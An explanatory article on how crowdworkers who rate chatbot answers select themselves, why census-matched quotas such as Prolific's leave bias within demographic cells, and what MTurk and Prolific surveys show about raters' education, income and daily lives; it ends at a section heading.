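# Self-selection of crowdworkers who rate AI answers, and why demographic quotas do not make them representative

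## Who rates AI answers, and what does a demographic quota promise?

Companies that develop AI chatbots pay people, called raters, to compare the chatbots' answers, score them and flag harmful ones. Developers use records of which answers raters preferred, called preference data, to train new models and evaluate finished ones.

People who rate AI answers choose to do so. They hear of a website or a contractor, sign up, choose which tasks to take, and leave when they like. Social scientists call this self-selection. People who choose to grade chatbot answers for a few dollars may differ from people who would never think of doing so. The usual remedy is a demographic quota, which sets the number of places for each age, sex or ethnic group, to be filled by volunteers from that group. Quotas make a sample match the census on those traits, but its members may still judge answers differently from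 the public.

### The rating task

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get a deposit back from a landlord, and the model writes two answers. Answer A takes four sentences and recommends a letter, then small claims court. Answer B fills a page, has headings, and advises seeing a lawyer. A rater reads both and marks a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales that force a choice. Before training, developers commonly discard how strong the preference was and keep only which answer won.

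The winners then train a second model, the reward model, to predict raters' choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and converts the gap between the two scores into a probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

With scores of 1.0 for A and 0.2 for B, the predicted probability that the rater chose A is 0.69. The penalty is −ln 0.69, about 0.37, if the rater chose A, and −ln 0.31, about 1.17, if the rater chose B. Training changes the scores more in the second case. After many comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no human has read, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

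The formula has no term for who did the rating. If 70 of every 100 raters prefer the short answer, the best-fitting gap is about 0.85 in its favour, whether the public would split 70 to 30 or 50 to 50. The preferred answer may also be wrong because, as Lambert notes, it only has to beat the alternative shown beside it.

Developers score a finished model with the same kind of comparison, showing raters its answers next to a rival's and counting the wins. AI judges now provide some of the judgements for both purposes, often by applying written principles or checklists. Each AI judgement costs under a cent, compared with a dollar or more for a human one. Lambert reports that leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

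### Where raters come from

Many of the early raters came from crowdsourcing platforms, where registered workers pick short paid tasks. The best known was Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which opened in 2005. Kauffman (2026), a former MTurk worker, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that the platform had more than 500,000 sign-ups at its peak. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 papers that used human feedback to steer language models and found that almost all relied on crowdworkers. Some teams recruited workers on MTurk or the freelance marketplace Upwork, while others hired the labelling contractors Scale AI or Surge AI.

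Amazon set 30 September 2026 as the closing date for MTurk, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*. By then the large developers had mostly switched to contractors, as The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reported. The developer writes the instructions, and the contractor recruits and manages the raters, who are known as a vendor pool. Lambert describes a smaller contract as worth around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks.

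Roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to the human feedback platforms of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, between May 2025 and April 2026. They generated about 133 million exchanges, or some 2,700 each on average, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that catalogues company policies, lists the work of such people as preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). Sources of training data for the earlier Claude 4 models included labelling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in, and so were also self-selected, according to the system card cited in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

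These pools resemble the opt-in panels used in survey research, which are standing lists of volunteers who answer questionnaires, often under quotas. Prolific, a platform that opened in 2014 for academic researchers, is something between a panel and a marketplace. Researchers can post either a questionnaire or a batch of AI answers to compare. The British and American raters for PRISM, a public preference dataset, came from Prolific's quota-based samples.

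For a probability sample, researchers draw at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses, so that everyone it covers has a known, non-zero chance of being invited. *Replication* (Tang, Birrell and Lerner, 2022)

used one such sample, the American Trends Panel of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, as its benchmark for online samples. Pew has recruited by address since 2018 and gives tablets to people without internet access. Some people still refuse, and Pew weights the answers (counts some respondents more than others) to compensate. But these refusals come after a random draw, which crowdwork platforms never make.

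### From hearing of the site to coming back

Selection on a platform happens in stages, and different people drop out at each. We can follow these stages through an imaginary applicant to Prolific, a 61-year-old white woman in Ohio who is a retired bookkeeper.

The bookkeeper first has to hear of Prolific. On 24 July 2021, a TikTok video promoting the site as a side job went viral. *We recently went viral on TikTok* (Charalambides, 2021) reports around 30,000 new sign-ups from the video, heavily skewed towards women in their twenties, like its creator. A co-founder of Prolific said, in remarks that Futurism reprinted, that women's share of responses on the platform rose from about half to as much as 75% for a few days. A quota on age and sex would have kept the number of young women in any one study steady that summer, but more and more of them would have been people who had watched the video,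 while the bookkeeper probably hears of Prolific some other way or not at all.

A worker also needs a reason to join. Kauffman turned to MTurk in 2015 after a serious illness left her needing to work from home, and she came to rely on it as a full-time job. She writes that the work was marketed to single parents, caregivers, people with disabilities and others who faced barriers to ordinary employment. She rejects the suggestion that workers like her simply chose low pay, since she had no meaningful alternative. The term "self-selection" is therefore slightly misleading. It covers both a retiree who is curious about AI and a person with no other income, and the same dataset includes ratings from both.

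After signing up, the bookkeeper will probably have to wait, because Prolific puts most applicants on a waitlist. Prolific's *What is the sign-up waitlist?* says that the company invites people based on the demographics and expertise researchers currently want, not in order of sign-up. Some people are invited within hours, and others wait for months or longer. If she is invited, she has to confirm an email address, a mobile phone number and an identity document. Prolific's *Verification and onboarding guide* warns that a mismatch between the document and what she stated about herself, such as her date of birth or gender, leads to a permanent ban. The check presumably keeps out many impostors, but also people who don't want to send a website a photo of their passport.

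The worker then has to reach a task before its places fill. On MTurk, very active workers completed many tasks before others could reach them. Tang and colleagues cite earlier research that estimated the effective population at about 7,000, a small fraction of registered workers. Researchers narrowed this pool further by admitting only workers with a track record. Following common practice, Tang's team required more than 50 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%. Prolific takes steps to distribute studies more fairly, but places still generally go to whoever comes first.

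When she sees the task, she decides whether it is worth her time. Prolific's *Methodological justification pack*, a set of model paragraphs for researchers to paste into their papers, gives the platform's minimum pay as $8 or £6 an hour. That rate is attractive to some people in her age group and trivial to others. She can also stop halfway or withdraw what she has submitted, which Prolific calls returning a submission. If the task asks her to grade violent or hateful text, the people who return it may well be the ones the text bothers most, and the data will not include their ratings.

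Finally, only some workers come back the next day. They supply more of the ratings than those who don't, and they make up a large share of the pool at any given moment.

### How Prolific fills a "representative sample"

Prolific sells quotas as a ready-made product under the name "representative sample", for the United Kingdom and the United States only. As of late 2026 Prolific's guide lists a standard version that matches age, sex and ethnicity to census figures, and two others that replace ethnicity with political affiliation or region. (The guide labels the regional version "UK only" and then lists four US regions; the companion page of frequently asked questions gives sample sizes for both countries.)

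| Version | Third trait, besides age and sex | Cells, US | Cells, UK | Sample size, US | Sample size, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ethnicity | 50 | 50 | 300–4,500 | 300–5,000 |
| Political | Party affiliation | 30 | 70 | 300–8,000 | 300–3,500 |
| Regional | Region | 40 | 120 | 300–3,500 | 300–9,000 |

A fourth version, for the US only, combines political affiliation with ethnicity and stops at 1,200 people.

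A cell is one combination of the quota traits. The standard version has five age brackets, two sexes and five ethnic groups, which makes 50 cells. The bookkeeper belongs to the cell of white women aged 55 and over. The categories are coarse, and the top age bracket groups a woman of 56 who still works with a woman of 88. The ethnic groups (White, Mixed, Asian, Black and Other) follow an official British scheme, so a US sample has no cell for Hispanic Americans, who make up about a fifth of the country.

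Prolific explains in its answers to researchers' questions that it allocates places in three steps. It first gives each cell one place, then distributes the remaining places in proportion to each cell's share of the national population, and finally rounds the fractions. In small samples, the first step distorts the proportions a little. A group that makes up 0.2% of the population should have 0.6 of a place in a sample of 300, but it gets a whole one. Large cells get less than their share as a result. If Prolific splits the other 250 places strictly by census share, a cell with 20% of the population receives 51 places in total, or 17% of the sample. With 3,000 participants, the same cell would get 19.7%, so the distortion mostly disappears in large samples.

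Once the study opens, volunteers fill the places on a first-come, first-served basis. They must live in the country and be fluent in its language, which excludes some residents counted in the census. Most samples reach at least 90% of their target within 48 hours. If places remain after that, the researcher may loosen the quotas. Prolific then drops the age limits on every unfilled place, and may move some places to another sex or ethnic group if that keeps the overall balance closer to the intended one. For instance, two places for Asian women in one age bracket become open to Asian women of any age.

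Prolific reports the result as a percentage for "accuracy", the number of trait requirements that participants met divided by the number they could have met. Its worked example has 1,000 participants and three traits, so 3,000 requirements. Of the participants, 900 match on all three traits, 80 on two and 20 on one:

(900 × 3 + 80 × 2 + 20 × 1) / 3,000 = 2,880 / 3,000 = 96%

The figure makes the sample sound better than it is, because one participant in ten fills a place meant for someone from another group. Those places were the hardest to fill, so the sample falls short on the groups the platform has most trouble reaching.

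### What the quota fixes and what it leaves to volunteers

When every place fills as planned, Prolific's quotas guarantee about the right number of people in each combination of age, sex and ethnicity, such as young Black men. Separate quotas for the three traits could all be met and still get that number wrong. An ordinary first-come sample doesn't guarantee even the separate totals. When Tang and colleagues recruited on Prolific, they found more than twice as many women as men among its US participants.

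But the quota doesn't control which white women over 55 fill the places set aside for them. Pew would recruit them from randomly drawn addresses, and would lend a tablet to a woman who had never been online. Prolific recruits them from women who heard of the site, wanted the work, passed the checks and happened to be logged in before the places filled. The company's template paragraphs describe such samples as "stratified", which in survey statistics usually implies a random draw within each group, but Prolific doesn't make one. How much this matters depends on whether the women who volunteer would rate answers differently from those who don't.

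Researchers cannot easily fix this gap with Prolific's own filters. For these census-matched samples, Prolific lets them exclude only named individuals and people who took part in their earlier studies, because further screening would upset the match. A team that wanted the right share of people without a degree in each demographic cell would have to build its own quotas. Prolific acknowledges in its guide that the sample does not fully represent people who stay off such platforms, because all participants are Prolific users, and says it plans to add education and socio-economic status.

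## Why can a sample match the census and still be unrepresentative?

Election pollsters had this problem long before crowdworkers rated AI answers. In the US presidential election of 1936, the magazine *Literary Digest* collected 2.3 million postal ballots and predicted a landslide for Alf Landon, who instead lost by a landslide. Gallup, Crossley and Roper predicted the right winner with much smaller quota samples. In 1948 Gallup and Roper used similar quotas and wrongly predicted that Thomas Dewey would win. Elliott and Valliant (2017) describe both episodes in *Inference for Nonprobability Samples* and explain that matching reduces selection bias as long as researchers can match on the traits that predict people's answers.

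If those traits are missing from the quota, an error can remain, and a short formula gives its size.

### The error that remains inside the cells

In the earlier example of the two answers about the landlord and the deposit, let Y be 1 for a person who would prefer answer A and 0 for a person who would prefer B. The developer wants to know the average of Y over the whole population.

Each person also has some probability ρ of taking part, which combines all the stages from hearing of the platform to reaching the task before the places fill. P_s is the share of the population in cell s. Mean_s and Cov_s are the mean and covariance over everyone in that cell, including those who never volunteer. The covariance of ρ and Y is positive if people who are more likely to take part also tend to prefer A, negative if they tend to prefer B, and zero if ρ and Y are uncorrelated.

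People enter the sample in proportion to ρ. Among the raters from cell s, the expected share who prefer A is therefore, to a close approximation:

mean_s(ρY) / mean_s(ρ)

The true share in the cell is mean_s(Y). By definition,

Cov_s(ρ, Y) = mean_s(ρY) − mean_s(ρ) × mean_s(Y)

Dividing both sides by mean_s(ρ) gives the cell's error:

mean_s(ρY) / mean_s(ρ) − mean_s(Y) = Cov_s(ρ, Y) / mean_s(ρ)

A quota that fills exactly gives every cell its correct share of the sample, so the cells' errors add up in the proportions P_s:

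bias = Σ_s P_s × Cov_s(ρ, Y) / mean_s(ρ)

*Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) gives the same expression for a whole population. A quota removes the error caused by the wrong mix of cells, but not the error within each cell.

The bias depends only on people's relative chances of taking part. If higher pay doubled everyone's chance, the covariance and the mean would both double, and the bias would not change. Higher pay reduces the bias only if it raises the chance proportionally more for reluctant people than for keen ones.

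### A cell that meets its quota and misses by 12 points

Suppose that half of white women aged 55 and over, the cell that includes the retired bookkeeper, use the internet heavily and half use it lightly. The numbers below are invented, but it is realistic for heavy users to be overrepresented. Elliott and Valliant cite a study that found too many heavy internet users and voters in Dutch online panels, and too few churchgoers.

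| | Share of the cell | Chance of taking part | Share of the cell's raters | Prefer answer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 50% | 0.9% | 90% | 70% |
| Light users | 50% | 0.1% | 10% | 40% |

The true figure is 55%, halfway between 70% and 40%. But heavy users are nine times as likely to take part, so the figure among raters is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 67%. The quota for white women over 55 has been filled correctly, and the result is still 12 points too high.

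The formula gives the same number. The mean of ρY is 0.5 × 0.009 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.00335. The mean of ρ is 0.005 and the mean of Y is 0.55, so their product is 0.00275. The covariance is the difference, 0.0006, and dividing it by the mean of ρ gives 0.0006 / 0.005 = 0.12.

The error in the whole sample also depends on the other cells. If this cell holds 20% of the population and the others are unbiased, the overall figure is off by only 2.4 points. If heavy users are over-represented and like answer A better to the same extent in every cell, the overall figure is off by the full 12 points. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect such errors when one trait, such as comfort with computers, affects volunteering in every age group.

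An error of 12 points also changes what a reward model learns. Under the formula in the previous section, a split of 55 to 45 corresponds to a gap of 0.20 between the two answers' scores, and a split of 67 to 33 to a gap of 0.71, so the model would learn a gap about three and a half times the correct size. With slightly different numbers, it would score the wrong answer higher. If 60% of heavy users and 30% of light users preferred A, 45% of the women in the cell would prefer A, but 57% of the raters would.

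### More raters make the wrong answer look more certain

A developer who doubts the 67% might pay for more raters. Suppose that every cell has the same make-up as the one above, and that samples of different sizes all report 67%. The usual 95% confidence interval, which allows only for the luck of the draw, then shrinks as follows:

| Raters | 95% interval around 67% | Contains the true 55%? |
|---|---|---|
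| 50 | 54.0% to 80.0% | Yes, just |
| 300 | 61.7% to 72.3% | No |
| 1,000 | 64.1% to 69.9% | No |
| 10,000 | 66.1% to 67.9% | No |

With 50 raters, the developer would at least know how uncertain the estimate was. With 300, the smallest census-matched sample that Prolific sells, the interval already excludes the true value. Meng (2018) calls this the Big Data Paradox ("the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves") in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*.

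A large number of volunteers can still be a tiny fraction of those who might have taken part, and that leaves a lot of room for selection. Bethlehem worked out the largest bias that is mathematically possible for a given average chance of taking part. It equals the standard deviation of the answers multiplied by √(1/mean(ρ) − 1). For an ordinary survey by Statistics Netherlands, in which about 70% of a random sample respond, the limit is 0.65 standard deviations. For 21minuten.nl, an open web survey that about 170,000 people completed in 2006, it is 8.61, or 13 times as much, because they made up only 1.3% of Dutch adults. These are worst cases, not forecasts. (On a yes-or-no question, 8.61 standard deviations would be an error of more than 100 points, so in practice the second limit rules out nothing.)

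### When matching is enough

Matching removes the bias if the covariance is zero in every cell, meaning that people's chance of taking part is unrelated to how they would rate within each cell. Statisticians then call the selection ignorable, given the matched traits. Zhang (1999), in *A Note on Post-Stratification When Analyzing Binary Survey Data Subject to Nonresponse*, states the equivalent result for samples that researchers adjust to match the population after collecting the data. The adjustment removes the bias entirely if nonresponse is independent of the answer within each cell.

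A sample with too many heavy users can still meet this condition. If heavy and light users both preferred answer A 70% of the time, a sample of 90% heavy users would also prefer it 70% of the time, matching the population. The condition also holds if heavy and light users are equally likely to volunteer, however much they disagree.

The same raters can therefore be fine for one comparison and misleading for another. Heavy and light users may well agree that an answer with the wrong filing deadline is worse, but they may disagree about whether a page of headings is better than four plain sentences. Meng points out that data quality always depends on the question, so a pool can't be certified as representative for every task a developer gives it.

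To test the condition, the developer needs some outside information about people who did not take part. Everyone in the sample took part, so the sample contains no direct information about how taking part relates to preferring A. Prolific's "accuracy" percentage does not help either, because it covers only the quota traits.

The 2020 paper *Adjusted Logistic Propensity Weighting Methods for Population Inference* assumes not only ignorable selection but also that every member of the population has some chance of taking part. An 80-year-old woman who has never been online has no chance of doing so. The absence of women like her does no harm if they would rate as others in their demographic cell do. Otherwise, researchers can't correct for it by weighting, because the sample has no ratings from such women to count more heavily.

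Bethlehem is pessimistic about meeting the first condition in practice. Matching works well if people within a cell hold similar views, because then it hardly matters which of them take part, but traits that divide a population this way are seldom available. Quotas often use age, sex and ethnicity because the census counts them, but these traits may not predict whether someone likes long answers.

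Election polls give some idea of how often matching falls short, because they can be checked against the votes. Before the British general election of 2015, pollsters set quotas and weights by age, sex, region, social grade and working status, but still misjudged the result. Elliott and Valliant report that an inquiry by Sturgis and colleagues considered eight explanations and concluded that the polls were wrong because the samples were unrepresentative and the statistical adjustments had not corrected for this.

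For the 2006 Dutch election, Bethlehem compared three polls that used weighted samples from web panels with a survey that drew names at random from the population register and interviewed people at home. The web polls were off by an average of 1.27, 1.45 and 2.00 seats per party, compared with 0.36 for the random sample. One web poll predicted 32 seats for the Socialist Party, which won 25, while the other two predicted 23. The web polls were less accurate even though they took place the day before the vote, while the interviews were spread over several weeks. However, this is only one election, and the surveys differed in how they interviewed people as well as in how they selected them.

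### When matching makes the error larger

Matching can also take a sample further from the truth. This happens if the wrong mix of cells was offsetting an error inside them.

In a hypothetical population that is half young and half old, 35% of the young and 55% of the old prefer answer A, so the true figure is 45%. Heavy users volunteer more in both groups, and the share of volunteers who prefer A is 12 points too high in each, at 47% for the young and 67% for the old. Without quotas, 80% of the raters are young, and the share of raters who prefer A is 0.8 × 47% + 0.2 × 67% = 51%, which is 6 points too high. Quotas that make each group half of the sample raise this to 57%, which is 12 points too high.

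The surplus of young raters had lowered the result by 6 points, because young people like answer A less. The quota corrected that error, which had been offsetting the other one. A researcher who saw only the ratings and the census would consider the second sample better because it matches the census more closely on age, but a closer match is not evidence of a smaller error. Quotas can still be useful, since the two errors could just as easily have been in the same direction, and correcting one would then have reduced the total error.

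### Data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty

Meng's paper contains an identity that shows how small a difference between volunteers and everyone else is enough to cause errors of this size. It replaces each person's chance of taking part with the plain fact of whether that person did. Let R be 1 for people whose answers the researcher has and 0 for all others, and let f be the fraction of the population who took part. The error of the sample average is then, as before, the covariance of R and Y divided by the mean of R. The mean of R is f and its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), so we can rewrite the error as

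error = corr(R, Y) × √((1 − f) / f) × σ_Y

The first factor, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, measures data quality by how strongly taking part correlates with the answer. The second measures data quantity and falls to zero when the whole population takes part. The third, σ_Y, is the standard deviation of the answers and measures how difficult the problem is. If everyone agreed, σ_Y would be zero and one rater would be enough. The identity is exact and needs no assumption about how people came to take part, provided that the recorded answers are true. It applies to a quota cell as well as to a whole country.

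In the cell of women over 55, f is 0.005, which makes the second factor 14.1, and σ_Y is 0.50. An error of 0.12 then requires a correlation of only 0.017, which researchers in most fields would dismiss as negligible. A random draw of about 17 women from the cell would typically miss by the same 12 points, so the cell's effective sample size, in Meng's term, is about 17, however many volunteers from it did the rating.

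Random sampling avoids this by keeping the correlation extremely close to zero. Its typical size is about one divided by the square root of the population, or 0.00008 for the roughly 140 million people who voted in the US in 2016. Nothing keeps it that small when people select themselves. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a large online election study that year. At that level, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

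Making a sample larger helps only when it approaches the whole population. With a correlation of 0.05, even an estimate from data on half of all eligible voters would be no more accurate than one from a random sample of 400. A few thousand raters are a tiny share of a population of hundreds of millions, so the accuracy of their results depends almost entirely on the correlation.

Meng also shows that weighting, the usual alternative to filling quotas in advance, can increase the error. Unequal weights multiply the error by a factor that grows with their spread. If the weights' standard deviation equals their mean and the sample is a small fraction of the population, the factor is about 1.4, so weighting reduces the error only if it cuts the correlation by more than roughly 30%.

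### The vaccine surveys of 2021

A researcher can calculate the correlation only if the true figure later becomes known. This happened with COVID-19 vaccination in the United States, because health authorities counted the people who had received a dose. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared these counts with survey estimates from January to May 2021. A survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000.

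Bradley and colleagues found that by May the Facebook survey was overestimating the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points and Household Pulse by 14. An Axios and Ipsos panel, which recruited its members by randomly selecting addresses, came much closer with only about 1,000 responses a week.

Meng's identity accounts for the difference between the two large surveys. If we round the adult population to 250 million and σ_Y to 0.5, and ignore the weights, the Facebook survey's error implies a correlation of about 0.011, and Household Pulse's error implies one of about 0.005. Household Pulse's correlation was less than half as large, but its error was nearly as big because its sample was less than a third the size. The Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10, and its error was about 170 times what we would expect from a random sample of 250,000.

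Both surveys had weighted their answers to match the population. The Facebook survey matched age and gender, much as a rater quota does. Household Pulse also matched race and education but was still off by 14 percentage points, so answering the survey was still linked to getting vaccinated among people of the same race and level of education. Unlike crowdsourcing platforms, both surveys had at least invited people at random, though most of those invited declined to answer.

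Results from other countries are broadly similar. In India, a Facebook-based survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. A carefully designed survey about a tenth of its size was still off by 14 points. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* covers 34 German surveys of vaccination among people aged 18 to 59. Their estimates ranged from 10.7 points too low to 17.8 too high, with a median absolute error of 9.8 points. Most of the early surveys were too low and most of the later ones too high. The bias on a single question can therefore change direction within a year, so a correction that worked at first may later increase the error.

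Some of these errors may have come from people who said they were vaccinated when they were not, rather than from who chose to take part. Vaccination is also an unusual subject, since people who distrusted the authorities may have avoided both the vaccine and the surveys. A preference for short answers over long ones may be much less closely linked to volunteering. Nobody has recorded how the whole public would judge the same pairs of AI answers, so researchers have no official count to check the ratings against. They have to look for traits on which raters and the public differ, and then find out whether those traits change the ratings.

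## How do raters compare with the public in education and income?

Workers on crowdsourcing platforms have more education than the public but tend to have lower household incomes. This is unusual, because education and income usually rise together. The best evidence comes from MTurk, which researchers studied for years before it closed.

### Degrees and modest incomes on MTurk

For *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study* (2016), Pew posted a paid questionnaire on MTurk and compared the American respondents with employed adults in 2015 census data.

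| | MTurk workers | Employed adults |
|---|---|---|
| College degree | 51% | 36% |
| No education beyond high school | 12% | 35% |
| Household income of $75,000 or less | 74% | 47% |
| Aged 49 or under | 88% | 66% |
| White | 77% | 65% |

A quota on age and ethnicity would correct the last two rows. It would change the other three only to the extent that education and income vary with age and ethnicity.

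Low pay probably explains part of the pattern. Of the workers, 52% said they earned less than $5 an hour, when the federal minimum wage was $7.25. Few people from well-off households would work for that, while reading and typing suit people who did well at school. Pew also varied the reward for its questionnaire to see whether more money would attract a different mix of people. The demographics barely changed, so better pay apparently did not bring in more reluctant people, at least among those already on the site.

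The retired bookkeeper from the earlier example would have been unusual on MTurk, where about one worker in eight was 50 or over. She would probably also have earned less, since 73% of workers over 50 made less than $5 an hour, compared with 46% of those under 30.

The education gap was smaller among the people who worked most. Among graduates, 60% spent ten hours a week or less on the site, compared with 42% of workers without a degree. If 51% of all workers were graduates, then about 42% of those who worked more than ten hours a week had a degree, only 6 points above the figure for employed adults.

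A quarter of the workers got all or most of their income from MTurk. Of this group, 32% had a degree, slightly fewer than among employed adults, although 81% had at least some education beyond high school. 61% lived in households with less than $40,000 a year, compared with 37% of other workers. If most of a batch of ratings came from this group, the raters would be about as likely as the public to have a degree but would have much lower household incomes.

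This makes it hard to correct for education and income separately. Suppose a researcher gives more weight to workers without degrees until the share of graduates matches the census. The sample's household incomes would probably fall even further below the public's, because 35% of workers without a degree depended on the site for most of their income, compared with 15% of graduates.

### Why a later survey found ordinary finances

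In *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?*, however, Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) found that the finances of people on MTurk look much like everyone else's. They surveyed 4,094 US workers in two rounds.

Unlike Pew, they had a nearly complete list of workers. The researchers are all affiliated with CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers run studies on MTurk and keeps a database of participants. When they checked the database against more than 7,500 workers whom other researchers had recruited directly, only 17 were missing. They took the 43,274 people in the database who had completed at least one task in October or November 2019, divided them into four groups by experience, and invited a random selection from each.

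Only the first round, of 2,026 people in December 2019, covered money and education. Moss and colleagues borrowed their questions from the polling company Gallup to compare the answers with national polls. On MTurk, 47% of people called their financial situation good or excellent, compared with 49% of Americans, and 16% called it poor, compared with 15%. MTurk workers were somewhat less likely to say they were saving a lot, and more likely to say they were running into debt.

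On education the two studies agree almost exactly. Moss and colleagues found that 49% of workers had at least a bachelor's degree, close to Pew's 51%, even though they drew their sample in a different way and four years later. Their income figures are also closer to Pew's than the conclusions suggest. Grouped into wider brackets, they look like this:

| Annual household income | MTurk workers | US households |
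|---|---|---|
| Under $20,000 | 13% | 15% |
| $20,000 to $59,999 | 45% | 33% |
| $60,000 to $99,999 | 25% | 22% |
| $100,000 to $150,000 | 12% | 15% |
| Over $150,000 | 5% | 15% |

About 73% of the workers lived in households with incomes below $80,000, compared with 60% of households nationally. The very poor are not over-represented, but every bracket between $20,000 and $80,000 is slightly over-represented, and the rich are scarce. In the original, narrower brackets, each figure is within a few points of the national one, except at the very top, and Moss and colleagues take this as a sign that the workers are financially typical.

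Most of the remaining conflict with Pew comes from the choice of benchmark. About 69% of the workers surveyed by Moss and colleagues were below $75,000, if we split the bracket containing that figure evenly. That is not far from Pew's 74%. But Pew compared its workers with employed adults, 47% of whom were below $75,000, while the share among all US households was 57%. Households overall are less well off because they include pensioners and people out of work. The gap is 27 points in Pew's comparison and about 12 points between Moss's workers and all households. The change of benchmark accounts for roughly ten points of that 15-point difference. All households are the more sensible benchmark for a chatbot meant for everybody.

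The Gallup questions also measure how people feel about their money rather than their income. A 28-year-old with no children, for example, may be content with an income of $45,000.

The two samples differ in how much people depended on the site. A quarter of Pew's respondents got most of their income from MTurk, while only 7.5% of those in the later survey described it as full-time work and 56% called it a form of paid leisure. Pew's questionnaire was open to anyone on MTurk until the places ran out, which favoured people who were always logged in. The later survey invited workers at random, so it also reached people who used the site only occasionally, and it probably describes MTurk's membership better. But rating tasks usually fill on a first-come basis too, so Pew's poorer and more dependent workers may better represent the people who supply the ratings.

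Inviting workers at random didn't remove self-selection. Among workers with fewer than 100 completed tasks, 11% of those invited took part, compared with 57% of those with more than 5,000. Moss and colleagues kept inviting people until each experience group reached its target size. This corrects for the groups' different response rates, but not for any differences between the newcomers who took part and those who didn't. The team's company benefits if researchers feel comfortable using MTurk, although the team disclosed this and published its data.

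### More time at home and alone

We can infer little about how people spend their days from their income and education. *The daily lives of crowdsourced U.S. respondents* (Rinderknecht, Doan and Sayer, 2025) collected time diaries, records of what a person did over a day, from 136 MTurk workers and 156 Prolific participants. It compared these with 468 diaries from the same period in the U.S. government's American Time Use Survey.

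Compared with people in the government survey, people on both platforms spent less time on housework, care work and travel, and more time at home and alone. MTurk workers generally spent more time working than the survey respondents, and Prolific participants had more leisure. This fits the idea that MTurk was a job for many of its users, while Prolific was more of a pastime.

These differences persisted when Rinderknecht and colleagues adjusted for demographics, so a quota would probably not have removed them. Some of the differences may come from the paid tasks, since people usually do such work alone at a computer. The samples are also small, and nobody in the study rated AI answers. Still, people's daily lives could affect how they judge some answers. For example, someone who looks after an elderly parent may want a chatbot's answer about medication to be short enough to read while doing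 other things, and such people seem to be less common on these platforms than in the country as a whole.

### Who rated answers for OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers have published little about the people who supplied their preference data, and most of it dates from 2020 to 2022, when a team of raters had a few dozen members.

OpenAI hired raters through Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, for an early project on summarising Reddit posts. Of the 21 who answered a voluntary, anonymous survey, 18 had a degree. The largest national groups were Americans (45%) and Filipinos (30%).

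OpenAI sent a similar survey to the raters for InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that 19 people answered and that three-quarters of them were under 35. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of what developers have disclosed, reports that there were 40 raters in total and that 90% of the survey's respondents had an undergraduate or master's degree. Just over half of the respondents were from South-East Asia and 17% were from the United States, so the American public isn't the right benchmark for most of them. But the share of adults with a degree isn't close to 90% in any country.

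*WebGPT* (2021), a paper on an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, describes the project's 56 contractors as generally highly educated, usually with at least an undergraduate degree, but gives no percentage. It attributes their education level to the difficulty of the work. Comparing two answers took about ten minutes.

| OpenAI project | Source of raters | People behind the education figure | Had a degree |
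|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Upwork, Scale, Lionbridge | 21 volunteers | 86% |
| InstructGPT | Upwork, Scale AI | 19 volunteers out of 40 | 90% |
| WebGPT | Upwork, Surge AI | 56 contractors, no percentages given | "Usually" |

The surveys were small, and people chose whether to answer. If 17 of the 19 InstructGPT respondents had a degree, the share among all 40 raters could be anywhere from 43% to 95%, depending on how many of the other 21 had one. But respondents in all three projects were more educated than the public, and even 43% is above Pew's figure for employed Americans. Education was probably the largest difference between these raters and the public, though nobody asked about household income.

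The developer made part of this selection itself. Ouyang and colleagues asked applicants to rank several answers by quality and to flag sensitive text, then measured how often they agreed with OpenAI's researchers. They set a soft cut-off of 75% agreement on both tasks. Applicants whose taste differed a lot from the researchers' were therefore less likely to get the job, whatever their age or sex. This may have kept out careless people, but it probably also kept out some careful people who preferred other answers.

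The researchers explain that the law prevented them from hiring contractors on demographic criteria, so they could not use a demographic quota to balance the team. Instead they asked applicants to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech, and took the answers into account. Research platforms such as Prolific can fill places by age, sex and ethnicity because they recruit participants for studies, but a developer that hires raters as contractors may not be able to.

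Anthropic also used crowdworkers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let these workers use their common sense to decide what counted as helpful or harmless. A rater's background can affect the result more under such brief instructions than under a detailed rulebook. The team wrote that researchers alone should not decide how deployed AI behaves, and suggested that an independent organisation could collect preference data with input from a wider range of people.

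For GPT-4 and the models that followed it, *Decoding Alignment* found no further information of this kind.

### Fifty dollars an hour, or fifteen

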